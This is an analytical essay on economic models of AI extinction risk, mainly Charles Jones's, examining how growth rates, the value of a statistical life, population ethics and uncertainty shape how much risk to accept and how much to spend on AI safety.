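In Jones's simple model, AI only raises consumption. In his second model, AI might also cure diseases, and the decision depends more on what counts as a benefit than on how fast consumption grows.

The planner in the second model decides once whether to adopt AI. If she does, there is a single chance that everybody dies immediately. If they survive, consumption grows faster for ever, and people may also live longer. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of the population dies each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set at 1, Jones's formula gives a welfare score, for each person alive today, of

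U = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly death rate and 0.01 is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, after allowing for births. The 7 is the ceiling on utility, and the subtracted term is what people lose by not yet having reached it. It shrinks as consumption grows.

Without AI the score is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, the score is 341.7. The planner accepts a risk of extinction of up to 4.9%, where the chance of survival times 341.7 equals 325.

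| What successful AI brings | Score (γ = 2) | Largest acceptable risk (γ = 2) | Largest acceptable risk (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 341.7 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350.0 | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Half the death rate, growth still 2% | 438.1 | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 458.0 | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Jones does not report the case in which the death rate falls and growth stays at 2%, but calculating it from his formula shows that longer lives account for nearly all of the 29%. Faster growth adds about three percentage points, so with γ at 2 even infinite consumption matters far less than whether the model includes health. Jones explains that a fall in mortality is "in the same units" as extinction. Both change how many years people live, whereas extra consumption soon brings utility close to its ceiling.

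The assumption that AI will halve the death rate is a forecast, and a very optimistic one. Few people would deny that longer lives are a benefit, and an economist who leaves them out gives them a weight of zero. More controversially, the second model also counts the benefit of having more people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean a larger population, and the planner adds up everyone's utility. If AI doesn't affect mortality, a planner who gives more weight to the distant future becomes more cautious. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, one such change lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because there are many more future lives to count.

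Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2024), in *Population and Welfare*, applied this kind of counting to the past. Worldwide, consumption per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1960, but welfare has grown by more than 6% a year if extra people count as a benefit. To calculate welfare growth, they multiply population growth by the value of a year of life and add the growth in consumption per person. Across countries, a year of life was worth nearly 3 times annual consumption per person on average. Mexico and South Africa rise sharply in the growth rankings under this measure, and China, Germany and Japan drop.

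The same arithmetic would change Jones's simple model. Suppose AI raised consumption per person by 4% a year and population by 1%. If the extra people are valued at six years' consumption each, they add the equivalent of 6 percentage points of consumption growth. A planner who counts them therefore uses a growth rate of 10% and switches the AI on at a 1% hazard rate, while one who doesn't uses 4% and leaves it off. The first planner thinks a 1% rise in population makes up for a 1% chance that everyone dies, which many people would reject even if they accepted every forecast.

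*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), tried several ways of valuing population in the second model, supposing that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk was 30% in the original version and 52% when births could rise too. It fell to 36% when each doubling of the population counted equally, and to 8% when additional people counted for still less. The models are rough, and the last hardly responds to population growth when it starts from today's population. But learning more about AI would not settle the choice between 52% and 8%, because that choice depends on how much additional people should count.

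### "It only measures output"

A defender of the technical view could answer that g need not measure well-being. The economics paper *GDP is a measure of output, not welfare* states this idea in its title. On this view, an economist forecasts output and says so, and anyone who cares about inequality or health can add those concerns afterwards. Simon Kuznets, who drew up the first comprehensive American national income figures, made a similar distinction. jimpresting2's newsletter essay in *Academic Literature on GDP as a Flawed Welfare Measure* quotes Kuznets's 1934 warning to Congress that nobody could adequately measure economic welfare without knowing how income was distributed.

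Measured output is less reliable than this reply implies. Suppose the string quartets in Trammell's example disappear after some years. People then have exactly the food they would have had if the quartets had never existed, but measured output is lower because it depends on the order of events. The economists Baqaee and Burstein conclude that real GDP is an unreliable metric for production as well as for welfare. But this is a defect of the index, not a hidden moral judgment, since two economists with opposite politics who followed the same rules would report the same number. The reply is therefore right about the forecast.

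An economist can't simply use forecast output growth as g in Jones's formula, because the formula weighs what a person can expect to lose against what the same person gains from consumption growing at rate g. In the illustration, nobody's consumption grows at 10%, so an economist who enters 10% because output grows at that rate is treating the population as if everyone's consumption did.

She could state her ethics separately, for instance by saying that she gives every pound of consumption the same weight. This would be honest, but a reader who disagreed could not use the 10%. He would need to know that it combines 18% for a tenth of the population with 2% for the rest, and he would need her forecasts of mortality, population and employment.

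The imaginary technician who has no view about what is good can make all those forecasts once somebody has told her which outcomes to cover. She can't combine them into one g, because that requires choosing how much weight each group gets. A minister could make that choice using the technician's figures. If a year of AI still cost 6%, the minister would find the AI worth using only if the richest tenth got more than a quarter of the total weight. That group gets 10% if everyone is weighted equally, 8% under Sen's rank weights, and 50% if weights follow spending.

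## The utility of life

Jones made up his hazard rates and chose a growth rate favourable to AI. But his figure for the value of a year of life, 6, comes from research on how people behave. If economists can infer the value of life from people's behaviour, perhaps they don't need their own opinion about it.

### Where the 6 comes from

Economists measure the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divide it by the size of the cut, and call the result the value of a statistical life (VSL). Jones uses a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years. He divides this by the years left and by average consumption of about $40,000 a year:

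v₀ = 10,000,000 / (40 × 40,000) = 6.25

He rounds this to 6. With log utility, a 10% growth boost and a 1% hazard rate, the rounding alone extends the use of AI from 37.5 years to 40.

Dividing by 40 also assumes that people care as much about a year of life at 79 as about next year. If they discount their own future, they are paying mostly for the next few years, so each of those must be worth more. At a personal discount rate of 1% a year, v₀ is 7.6 and the planner stops after 24 years. At 3%, v₀ is 10.7 and she never switches the AI on. The planner's discount rate ρ cancels out of Jones's formula, but the personal rate does not, because it helps to determine v₀. The personal rate is a matter of fact, though economists' estimates of it vary widely.

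### How economists price a small risk

Suppose two jobs need the same skills, but one kills an extra worker in every 10,000 each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Ten thousand workers in the dangerous job together receive an extra $10 million, and on average one of them dies, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. Each worker has accepted $1,000 for a small risk of death, and none has agreed to die for $10 million.

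Jobs differ in many ways, so economists compare large numbers of workers and try to adjust for education, experience and industry. In 2003 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy reviewed this research and found a median value of a statistical life of about $7 million for American workers. The Harvard Crimson illustrates the trade-off between money and risk with a police officer who takes a pay cut for a safer beat, and with spending on smoke detectors and bicycle helmets.

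Other economists use surveys to ask people, for example, how much they would pay for a road improvement that cuts their yearly risk of dying from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Surveys can include people who don't choose between safer and more dangerous jobs. But respondents often name almost the same sum for a cut twice as large, so the estimated VSL depends on the size of the risk reduction in the question.

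Despite these difficulties, a VSL is an empirical finding. The technician could estimate it, since someone who thinks workers demand too little pay for risky work would get the same answer from the same data as someone who thinks they demand too much.

But the finding is imprecise, and Jones's results are sensitive to it. With log utility, each $1.6 million increase in the VSL shortens the use of AI by ten years.

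| VSL | Value of a year of life, v₀ | Years of AI use (γ = 1) | Risk of extinction (γ = 1) | Years of AI use (γ = 2) | Risk of extinction (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.8 million | 3 | 70 | 50% | 10 | 10% |
| $7 million | 4.4 | 56 | 43% | 7.2 | 7% |
| $8 million | 5 | 50 | 39% | 6.1 | 6% |
| $9.6 million | 6 | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| $16 million | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The $7 million is Viscusi and Aldy's median, though in prices from some twenty years ago. The $8 million is close to a figure that the American Environmental Protection Agency has recommended, according to the blog Afflictor. More research on wages could narrow the range, but it could not show that the price of a small risk to one worker is the right number for a model of human extinction.

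### From a small risk to a large one

If a worker accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, we still don't know how much she would want for a 1 in 10 risk. In Jones's model, AI carries a risk of 1 in 100 each year, or about 1 in 3 over forty years. Jones extrapolates from small risks to large ones by assuming a utility function, and the result depends on its curvature γ.

Suppose someone faces a single risk of death and, if she survives, a permanently higher level of consumption. The formula gives the smallest rise that would make her accept:

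| Risk of death | Rise in consumption (γ = 1) | Rise in consumption (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 95% | 200% |
| 15% | 188% | no rise is enough |

Two people could respond identically to every risk in the wage studies and still demand very different pay rises to accept a 15% risk of death. Economists could look for evidence among people who face large risks, such as patients deciding on dangerous surgery, but these people are seldom accepting the risk in exchange for money. The pay rise someone would demand is still a fact about her, even if nobody has measured it.

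The method fails when death is certain. For tiny risks, it hardly matters whether an economist asks what people would pay to avoid the risk or what they would accept to bear it. But the most anyone can pay to avoid certain death is everything she has, while no sum would persuade most people to die tomorrow.

In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, said that the standard tools of economics suit marginal changes and risks that can be priced, but that giving up cost–benefit analysis would leave no disciplined way to account for the scale of extinction. He seems right, since a government that permits a risk has in effect decided how much risk it will accept, whether or not it calculates the costs and benefits.

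### From one death to everyone's

The worker in the wage studies also assumes that the rest of the world will carry on without her. Part of the $1,000 may compensate her for the grief and lost income her death would bring to her family. If everyone died, nobody would be left to grieve, so this part makes her price too high to apply to extinction. But she may also accept the risk more readily because her children would survive her, which would make her price too low.

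Growiec and Prettner give a reason to expect the second effect to be stronger. A person can hedge against her own death by having children, but humanity as a whole has no such protection, so evolution should have made us warier of a risk to everybody at once than of the same risk to each of us separately. If so, a VSL understates how much people mind extinction. Economists could test this by asking people. As with people's concern for their descendants, though, the answer would change the planner's score for extinction only if she thinks that what people want should count.

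### One country's price

The $10 million is an American figure, but an AI that ended humanity would kill people everywhere. Under Jones's formula with log utility, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to someone who consumes $40,000 a year, but only 3.7 to someone who consumes $4,000. A planner for a world where everyone consumes $4,000 a year would run the AI for 63 years, with a 47% risk of extinction. So replacing the American figure with one for poorer people leads the planner to accept more risk, as long as the growth reaches them.

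Jones uses the average American for simplicity, but averaging requires choosing how much weight to give each person. For the same two people over forty years, the formula values the richer person's life at $9.6 million and the poorer person's at about $590,000. If the planner adds up money, one richer life counts as much as 16 poorer ones. If she adds up utility, it counts as much as 1.6, and if she thinks that lives matter equally, it counts as much as one.

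Poor people pay less for safety, mainly because they have less money. This fact doesn't imply that their deaths matter less. An economist who adds up willingness to pay across rich and poor has chosen to let income determine how much each person's life counts.

### The constant that returns 6

Nobody measures ū, the constant that lifts the score for life above zero. Jones solves for whichever value makes a year of life worth 6 years' consumption to the average American. That gives

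ū = 6 for γ = 1, and ū = 6 + 1/(γ − 1) for γ above 1

so ū is 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3.

The formula is adjusted to give the right value for the average American, but it also assigns values to everybody else, and those can be badly wrong. In particular, it implies a level of consumption at which being alive has zero utility, the same as being dead. That level is about $100 a year with log utility, about $5,700 with γ at 2, and about $11,100 with γ at 3.

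Someone who lives on $4,000 a year scores −3 when γ is 2, so a planner who took the formula literally would count her death as an improvement. Jones does not apply it to anyone so poor. But billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year, and they go to great lengths to stay alive, which is good evidence that the formula is wrong about them. To include them, an economist would have to change the formula's shape or replace the value of 6.

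Growiec and Prettner instead set zero utility at subsistence, the consumption below which a person dies, and call it essential that nobody alive has negative utility. This avoids the absurd result for poor people, but the value of a year of life is then no longer an input, because it follows from γ and from how far today's consumption is above subsistence.

The published results in their comparison of immediate extinction with a future of rapid growth match their formula if today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. This would be true if they measured consumption in dollars a year and set subsistence at one dollar. With γ at 2, a year of life would then be worth about 47,000 years of consumption.

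When γ is 2, their planner will accept only a tiny risk of extinction, mostly because of where they set the point at which life has zero utility. The table varies only this point and keeps their welfare formula, a discount rate of 3%, and growth of 30% with AI and 1.75% without it.

| Life scores zero at | Value of a year of life today (γ = 2) | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|
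| 1/7 of today's consumption (Jones's calibration) | 6 | 7.8% |
| 1/50 of today's consumption | 49 | 1.1% |
| 1/47,000 of today's consumption | 47,000 | 0.001% |

The wage studies can rule out the last row as a description of how people behave. If someone who consumes $47,000 a year valued each year of life at 47,000 times that amount, she would want almost $9 million to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing forty years. Workers accept far less. Growiec and Prettner could reply that a planner should care more about extinction than workers care about accidents, and many people would agree. But that is an ethical claim, and here the choice of a unit for consumption determined the value placed on life.

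### When the zero is free

Jones is right that setting the utility of death to zero is a free normalization when the same people exist in every outcome. The planner's choices then depend only on the difference in utility between life and death, which we can estimate from the wage studies.

The choice of zero on the utility scale can change a ranking by total score only when populations differ in size. Suppose one world contains 10 people who each score 6, and another contains 12 people who each score 4.5. The totals are 60 and 54, so the first is better. Shifting the scale to add 5 points to everyone's score makes the totals 110 and 114, so the second is better. The order changes because the shift adds 5 points for each of the two extra people in the second world, while people who don't exist in the first world add nothing to its total on either scale. So when a planner adds up scores across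 populations of different sizes, a score of zero means a life whose existence makes the world neither better nor worse.

The philosopher John Broome calls this the neutral level for existence in his book *Weighing Lives* (2004). He distinguishes it from the level at which dying would be neither better nor worse for a person who is already alive. A worker's wage is some evidence of the second level, because it concerns her own death, but it is no evidence of whether the world would be better with more people in it.

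Broome argues against the common view that adding a person is neutral however well she would live, provided her life is not a bad one. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If having the child were exactly as good as having none in both cases, the two lives would have to be equally good, which they aren't. So at most one level of wellbeing can be neutral in this sense. Someone could answer that the worlds with and without the child can't be compared, so neither is better and they aren't equally good. Broome replies that if a birth came with a real loss for someone else, this kind of neutrality might prevent us from saying that the two together made things worse.

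If a life barely worth living is above the neutral level, a large enough population of people with such lives is better than a small, happy one. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and Growiec and Prettner note that it follows from adding up everyone's utility. A higher neutral level avoids it, but then adding a person whose life is modestly good and who is glad to be alive makes the world worse.

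### Future people in Jones's model

The neutral level matters even in Jones's simple model, where the population is constant, because the planner adds up welfare over an endless future and extinction would prevent all later births. If 1% of the population dies each year and births replace them, and the planner discounts the future at 1% a year, half of the discounted years of life at stake would be lived by people not yet born.

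Jones gives those people a score of zero if they are never born, the same score he gives people who die. Suppose a planner with log utility instead thinks the neutral level for existence is 4, which on Jones's scale is the life of someone who consumes about $5,400 a year. She still counts the full loss when a living person dies, but she subtracts 4 from the loss for each year of a life that never begins. Averaged over both groups, she subtracts 2, so she runs the AI for 60 years, as does the planner who counted the good lives of the AI systems.

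Her discount rate, ρ, now matters as well, because it no longer cancels. The technician who left it blank would have to ask for it. At 3% a year over her 50-year horizon, only a quarter of the discounted years belong to future people.

A planner who ignored future people would stop after forty years, just as Jones's planner does, because leaving them out of his model removes their share of both the benefits and the losses. His answer does depend on what it takes for a new life to count as a gain. Economists wouldn't learn this by studying how parents decide whether to have children, because those decisions show what parents want for their families, not which lives improve the world.

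### $50,000 or $10 million

Other writers have put a price on extinction directly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses economic damage as a rough measure to compare the severity of twelve scenarios in which people lose control of AI. For extinction, it averages the total wealth of the world, $487 trillion, and an estimate of $600 trillion by the American judge Richard Posner, who assumed that a life is worth $50,000.

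Posner's figure of $600 trillion comes from his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, which asks how society should deal with risks that could end civilisation or the human race (Parson 2007, *The Big One*). It equals 12 billion lives at $50,000 each. With 8 billion lives at Jones's $10 million each, the cost of extinction is $80,000 trillion, or 133 times as much.

The difference would matter to anyone who used the figure to judge a risky project. One of the dangers Posner considered was that a particle accelerator might set off a catastrophe. The accelerator cost $2 billion, according to The Harvard Crimson. If extinction costs $600 trillion, a 1-in-300,000 chance of causing it has an expected cost equal to the price of the accelerator. If extinction costs $80,000 trillion, a 1-in-40-million chance has the same expected cost.

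Wage data can show that a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $50,000 is far too low to describe what Americans pay for safety. It implies that a worker would accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $5 a year. By Jones's formula with log utility, a VSL of $50,000 fits someone who consumes about $660 a year, and most people in the world consume more than that.

Posner himself did not apply the $50,000 figure to Americans. Reason reports a talk in which he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life and adding $300 trillion for pain and suffering. By these figures, the plague would cost more than the extinction of all 12 billion people at $50,000 each. He might have chosen $50,000 as a deliberately low figure, to show that a precaution is worth its cost even if each life is given a low value. A low figure can reasonably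 be used to argue for a precaution, but it cannot show that a risk is small enough to accept.

The $10 million figure also doesn't apply to the whole world, because people who live on $1,000 a year can't pay at American rates. Average world output per person is about $14,000, according to Stix and colleagues' figures. If everyone valued a year of life at six times that amount, the world total over forty years would be roughly $27,000 trillion. Better data on wages and incomes could improve that estimate considerably.

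No such data could refute someone who values every life at $10 million because she thinks a government should not treat a poor person's life as worth less. She isn't predicting what anyone will pay. To argue with her, we would have to ask what she wants the number for, and whether she would also use it to decide how much a poor country should spend on hospitals.

Stix and colleagues use a different kind of measure, the world's wealth, arguing that extinction would destroy all of it. That total includes the price of every house but not the value of the residents' lives. It is closer to the most that humanity could pay to survive than to what survival is worth.

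This matters little for their purpose, because they plot the scenarios on a logarithmic scale and extinction comes out worst in any case. They also acknowledge that economic damage may not be the best measure and suggest health or well-being as alternatives. But they also use the $50,000 in their estimate of about $120 trillion for a pandemic that kills between 25% and 35% of humanity. At $10 million a life, the same pandemic would cost $24,000 trillion, or 44 times their figure for extinction. Anyone using their figures in a cost–benefit analysis would need to change both the pandemic and the extinction estimates.

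A writer for Mises Daily calls the $600 trillion a *reductio ad absurdum* of the whole approach, because some things have no price. The odd results do show that a total in dollars poorly describes what extinction would destroy. But a planner still has to decide how much risk to accept for how much growth, and v₀ is a way of stating that decision.

### Whose values?

The best defence of the 6 is that it comes from the people whose lives are at stake. An economist who rejected it would have to replace it, probably with her own opinion of what other people's lives are worth. The worker who took the dangerous job knew what she needed the money for. On this view, Jones's planner just takes the rate at which people already trade safety for consumption and applies it to AI.

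This defence has force because it rules out a modeller picking 3 because he is excited about AI, or 10 because he is afraid of it. It also lets readers check the number, which no one can do for the hazard rate.

But respecting people's own choices is a value judgment, although a widely shared one, and it supports the 6 only to the extent that those choices resemble the one being modeled. The worker could have refused the job, and she accepted a risk to herself in return for pay. Nobody can opt out of an AI that might kill everyone, and some of the people it puts at risk may get none of the growth. Treating her wage as consent to that risk attributes to her a view she has never expressed.

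Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that their careers suggest they are unusually tolerant of such risks. If so, the average American's price would not apply to the people who decide either.

Respect for people's values might therefore be a reason to ask them about extinction directly, even though survey answers about small probabilities are unreliable. An economist could ask how large a chance of everyone's death people would accept for a doubling of their income, and whether the answer changes if the risk falls on them alone. But the technician counting the replies would still need to be told whether to give a reply from someone on $660 a year the same weight as one from an American, and how to account for children, who would bear the risk for longest and whom the survey would probably leave out.

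## Reporting results for many parameter values: Jones on safety spending

An economist who does not want to choose between weights, hazard rates or values of life could calculate an answer for each, publish them all, and let a minister or a voter pick. Bergson and Samuelson had a similar idea when they wrote value judgments into the social welfare function as assumptions. Publishing every answer is the strongest defence of the technical view, because it works even if some of the parameters are not plain facts.

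Jones's second paper on the dangers of AI, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), is a good test of this defence because he varies most of his parameters. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it less likely to kill everyone.

### The model

Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year.

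This would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk, so the model also needs an assumption about how well spending works. A representative agent has an income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a dangerous period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or does not. She chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

where u(c) is her utility during the period, V is the utility of the rest of her life if she survives, and β discounts the future. Here δ(x) is the risk of extinction over the whole period, not a yearly hazard rate, and it falls as spending rises:

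δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−ax)

The risk is δ₀ with no spending, and unlimited spending would remove a fraction φ of it. The constant a determines how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets a through another parameter, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate.

| Parameter | Starting value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0–2% |
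| Share of the risk that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, ξ | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Length of the dangerous period, T | 10 years | 5–20 years |

At the starting values, spending a year's GDP on safety would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones has no measurements of φ or ξ, and his ranges for them cover almost every possible value.

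The agent keeps spending until one more dollar would lower her utility today by as much as it would raise her expected future utility. The table gives the result for the starting values and for changes to one of them at a time.

| Change from the starting values | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
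| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A future generation as large as the present one also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each of the five parameters 10 million times and calculates the best spending for each draw. Every value in a parameter's range is equally likely. The best spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year, which Jones calls "stunning", and is at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs. These figures give no weight to future generations.

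In 33.1% of the runs, the best spending is zero. Jones shows that this happens roughly when

ξ · T · W < 1

where W is the value of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At the starting values W is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the left side would be 0.6 and the agent would spend nothing. She would also spend nothing if the risk were 0.1%. So someone who thinks AI is safe and someone who thinks nothing can stop it from killing us could agree on a budget of zero.

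### Ten years of spending

The spending figures look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. At the starting values, each person gives up 15.8% of consumption for ten years. Jones assumes she consumes $56,000 a year, so this comes to about $88,000 in total. In return, the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life at $7.5 million by the end of the period, because ten of the forty remaining years have passed. The cut in risk is therefore worth about $25,000, much less than the $88,000 it costs.

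The formula seems to compare the effect of ten years' spending with the loss of only one year's consumption. If the agent counted the loss in all ten years, the best spending would be zero at the starting values and in every row of the second table except the last, where it would be just under 3%.

Even with the full cost counted, safety spending is still worthwhile once the risk reaches about 2.4%, and Jones's 15.8% would be the right answer for a risk of 10%. In the survey Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the questions were not about extinction alone. Jones's results remain useful for testing the defence, which concerns how economists should report their results, but the percentages are not a reliable guide to how much to spend.

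### Tables and averages

Each row of the second table is a conditional statement. For example, if the risk is 0.5% and the other values are as stated, the formula gives 8.3%. A reader who thinks the risk is 2% can use a different row, and no reader has to accept Jones's opinion about the risk. The imaginary technician with no view about what is good could produce the whole table.

The 8.1% average, by contrast, depends on the probabilities Jones chose for each value. When he lets the risk range from 0 to 10% instead of 0 to 2%, the average rises to 20.7% because the simulation draws high risks more often, although the answer for any given risk stays the same. Similarly, an author who thought risks of 0.5% and 2% equally likely would report an average of about 16% from those two rows, while one who thought 0.5% nine times as likely would report about 10%.

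Choosing these probabilities need not involve ethics. An economist who thinks low risks are more likely is making a forecast, even if she has little evidence for it. But one of the ranges is for the value of a life. Suppose one minister is certain that a life is worth $5 million and another is certain that it is worth $15 million. By Jones's formula, the first should spend 8.3% of GDP and the second 20.2%. The average, about 14%, is too high for one and too low for the other, and an economist who reports it has made a compromise on their behalf. Jones partly avoids this problem by giving factual reasons for the range. He says the low end is for people who think existing estimates are too high and the high end allows for longer lives after AI. However, the range can also hide a disagreement about values.

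The average may also be wrong for a planner who accepts all of Jones's probabilities but is unsure which parameter values are right. The best spending level for her can differ from the average of the best levels for each case. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that spending works as it does at the starting values and a four-in-five chance that it does nothing. The best spending is 15.8% in the first case and zero in the second, so the average is about 3%. But by Jones's formula she should spend nothing, because a one-in-five chance of success does not justify the first dollar.

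Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised another possibility in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. A planner who dislikes unknown odds could act as though the worst probability she cannot rule out were true. She would not need to judge how likely each value in Jones's range is, but the highest value would determine her answer. With the other starting values unchanged, she would spend 23.2% of GDP if the range ended at 2% and about 40% if it ended at 10%.

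### Results that hold across rival values

Jones's claim that spending at least 1% of GDP can be justified "for most of the scenarios" depends on the choice of probabilities, just as the average does, because it is based on a count of runs. With the wider range of risks, the share of runs at or above 1% rises from 65.1% to 86.5%.

A lower spending target would be justified in only slightly more runs. In conference slides dated August 2025, Jones concluded that it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. But the best spending is between zero and 1% of GDP in only 1.8% of runs, and in the rest it is either zero or at least 1%. It therefore reaches a third of 1% in at most 66.9% of runs.

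Jones's claim about future generations is more secure. Counting their welfare adds to what extinction would destroy, so it can only raise the optimal amount of spending. Someone who cares only about people alive today and someone who cares about everyone who will ever live can therefore agree to spend at least what the first would choose, without settling how much future people matter.

Shulman and Thornley rely on a similar point about catastrophes in general. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, have argued for much more spending to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on that argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already supports spending much more.

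The agreement has limits. Someone who thinks that most future lives would be bad could subtract them instead of adding them. With Jones's formula and starting values, the best amount to spend would fall to zero once she had subtracted a little over three-quarters of the value of the lives now at stake. People who agree about future generations may still disagree about the risk, and therefore about how much to spend.

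### Chevalier's asteroids

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier tested whether governments spend as though they valued lives the way Jones does by looking at the American programme to protect the Earth from asteroids. Like AI, an asteroid could kill everyone, and one country's spending protects other countries too.

She estimates that without the programme, the yearly risk of an asteroid wiping out all or much of the United States would be about 2.4 in a million, and she guesses that the programme has halved it. Over ten years, that saves about 4,100 of 340 million Americans on average. On a generous estimate, this costs $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

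If we put her figure into Jones's formula, the best spending at the starting values falls from 15.8% to zero. None of his 10 million runs could have included her figure, because his range for the value of a life starts at $5 million, or about $3.75 million by the end of the ten years.

Chevalier does not conclude that a life is worth $0.75 million. Jones counts extinction as the sum of the individual deaths, and people may really mind it less than that. But they may also find small probabilities hard to judge, or governments may hope that other countries will pay. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority, so low spending may not reflect what voters want.

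Her figure is a fact about what the government paid. Somebody still has to decide whether to treat that spending as evidence of what Americans value or as a mistake they should correct. The same applies to the wage studies behind the $10 million estimate. A table can include a row for each figure.

### Betz's defence

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends this way of reporting in general terms in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013). He answers Rudner and Douglas's argument that scientists need moral judgments to decide how much evidence is enough. He thinks democracy gives us a reason to want value-free advice, since elected institutions, not a handful of experts, should choose a society's goals.

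Rudner's argument assumes that scientists have to accept or reject plain hypotheses, such as "dioxins cause cancer". Betz replies that they can report hedged ones instead. Jeffrey had proposed that they report probabilities, but Betz also allows weaker statements when nobody can give a probability. A scientist can say that something is possible given what we know, or that a result follows from certain assumptions. She can even write "given these moral assumptions, this policy is best", because she does not assert the assumptions.

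His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. In its guidance, the IPCC tells its authors to match how precise their statements are to how much they know. If they know very little about a quantity, they should say so. With more knowledge, they can give its sign, order of magnitude or range. They should give a full probability distribution only when the evidence supports one.

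Douglas had anticipated this defence, arguing that an estimate of uncertainty may itself be wrong and that a scientist who considers that error too small to matter has made a moral judgment. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as well established as the claim that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia. Those claims could also be wrong, but decision-makers rightly take them for granted.

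Following Betz, an analyst could tell a minister that extinction risks of 0.1% and 10% are both consistent with what anyone knows, and that Jones's formula gives no spending for the first and about 40% of GDP for the second. Unlike the 8.1% average, this does not require the minister to accept the analyst's probabilities, but it is much less useful for writing a budget. Betz could say that the minister should decide how cautious to be, and I agree, but current knowledge rules out very few estimates of the risk of human extinction.

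Betz defends value-free science only against the argument from inductive risk and leaves aside Putnam's argument about thick concepts. Hedging a claim does not remove the thick concepts in it. If a statement begins "if the existential risk is 1.8%", the reader still has to know whether that figure includes outcomes in which people live comfortably under AI rule.

### Mapping whole policies

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) accept Putnam's argument, so they do not expect hedging to make advice value-free. In *Cartography of pathways*, they propose that experts make the values explicit by working with the people affected to map several complete policies, each with its aims, means and consequences, including side effects. They compare the experts to mapmakers and the politicians to navigators.

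Following Dewey, they argue that nobody can judge an aim without knowing what it takes to reach it. Suppose a government wants to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible and decides to burn a lot of fuel made from crops. If the crops take land from food production and raise food prices, the government has to add food security to its aims, and it might even reconsider the 2°C target. This is close to Sen's point that a fact can change a value judgment, but here people learn the fact only when they work out the policy in detail.

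Jones's table is a poor map by this standard, because x is an amount of money and the model doesn't specify what it buys. His slides mention slowing AI down, concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research, and taxing AI chips to pay for safety work. These policies could cost the same but affect different people. Lashkari adds that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so a planner cannot choose safety spending separately from growth. A map would show a minister what she gives up under each policy, which a percentage of GDP cannot do.

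### Who chooses the rows

Nobody can map every policy or print a row for every value, so someone has to choose which to include. Edenhofer and Kowarsch acknowledge the danger in this choice, quoting the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They want politicians and other interested people to help choose the policies, and the choice to reflect the main political disagreements. This would spread the power more widely, but someone would still have to decide whom to invite.

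Jones used risks of 0–2%, well below the medians in the survey he cites, to show that even a low risk could justify large spending. That is a fair way to argue with sceptics. But his main results don't include a risk high enough for readers who trust the survey, or a value of life low enough for readers who share Chevalier's doubts.

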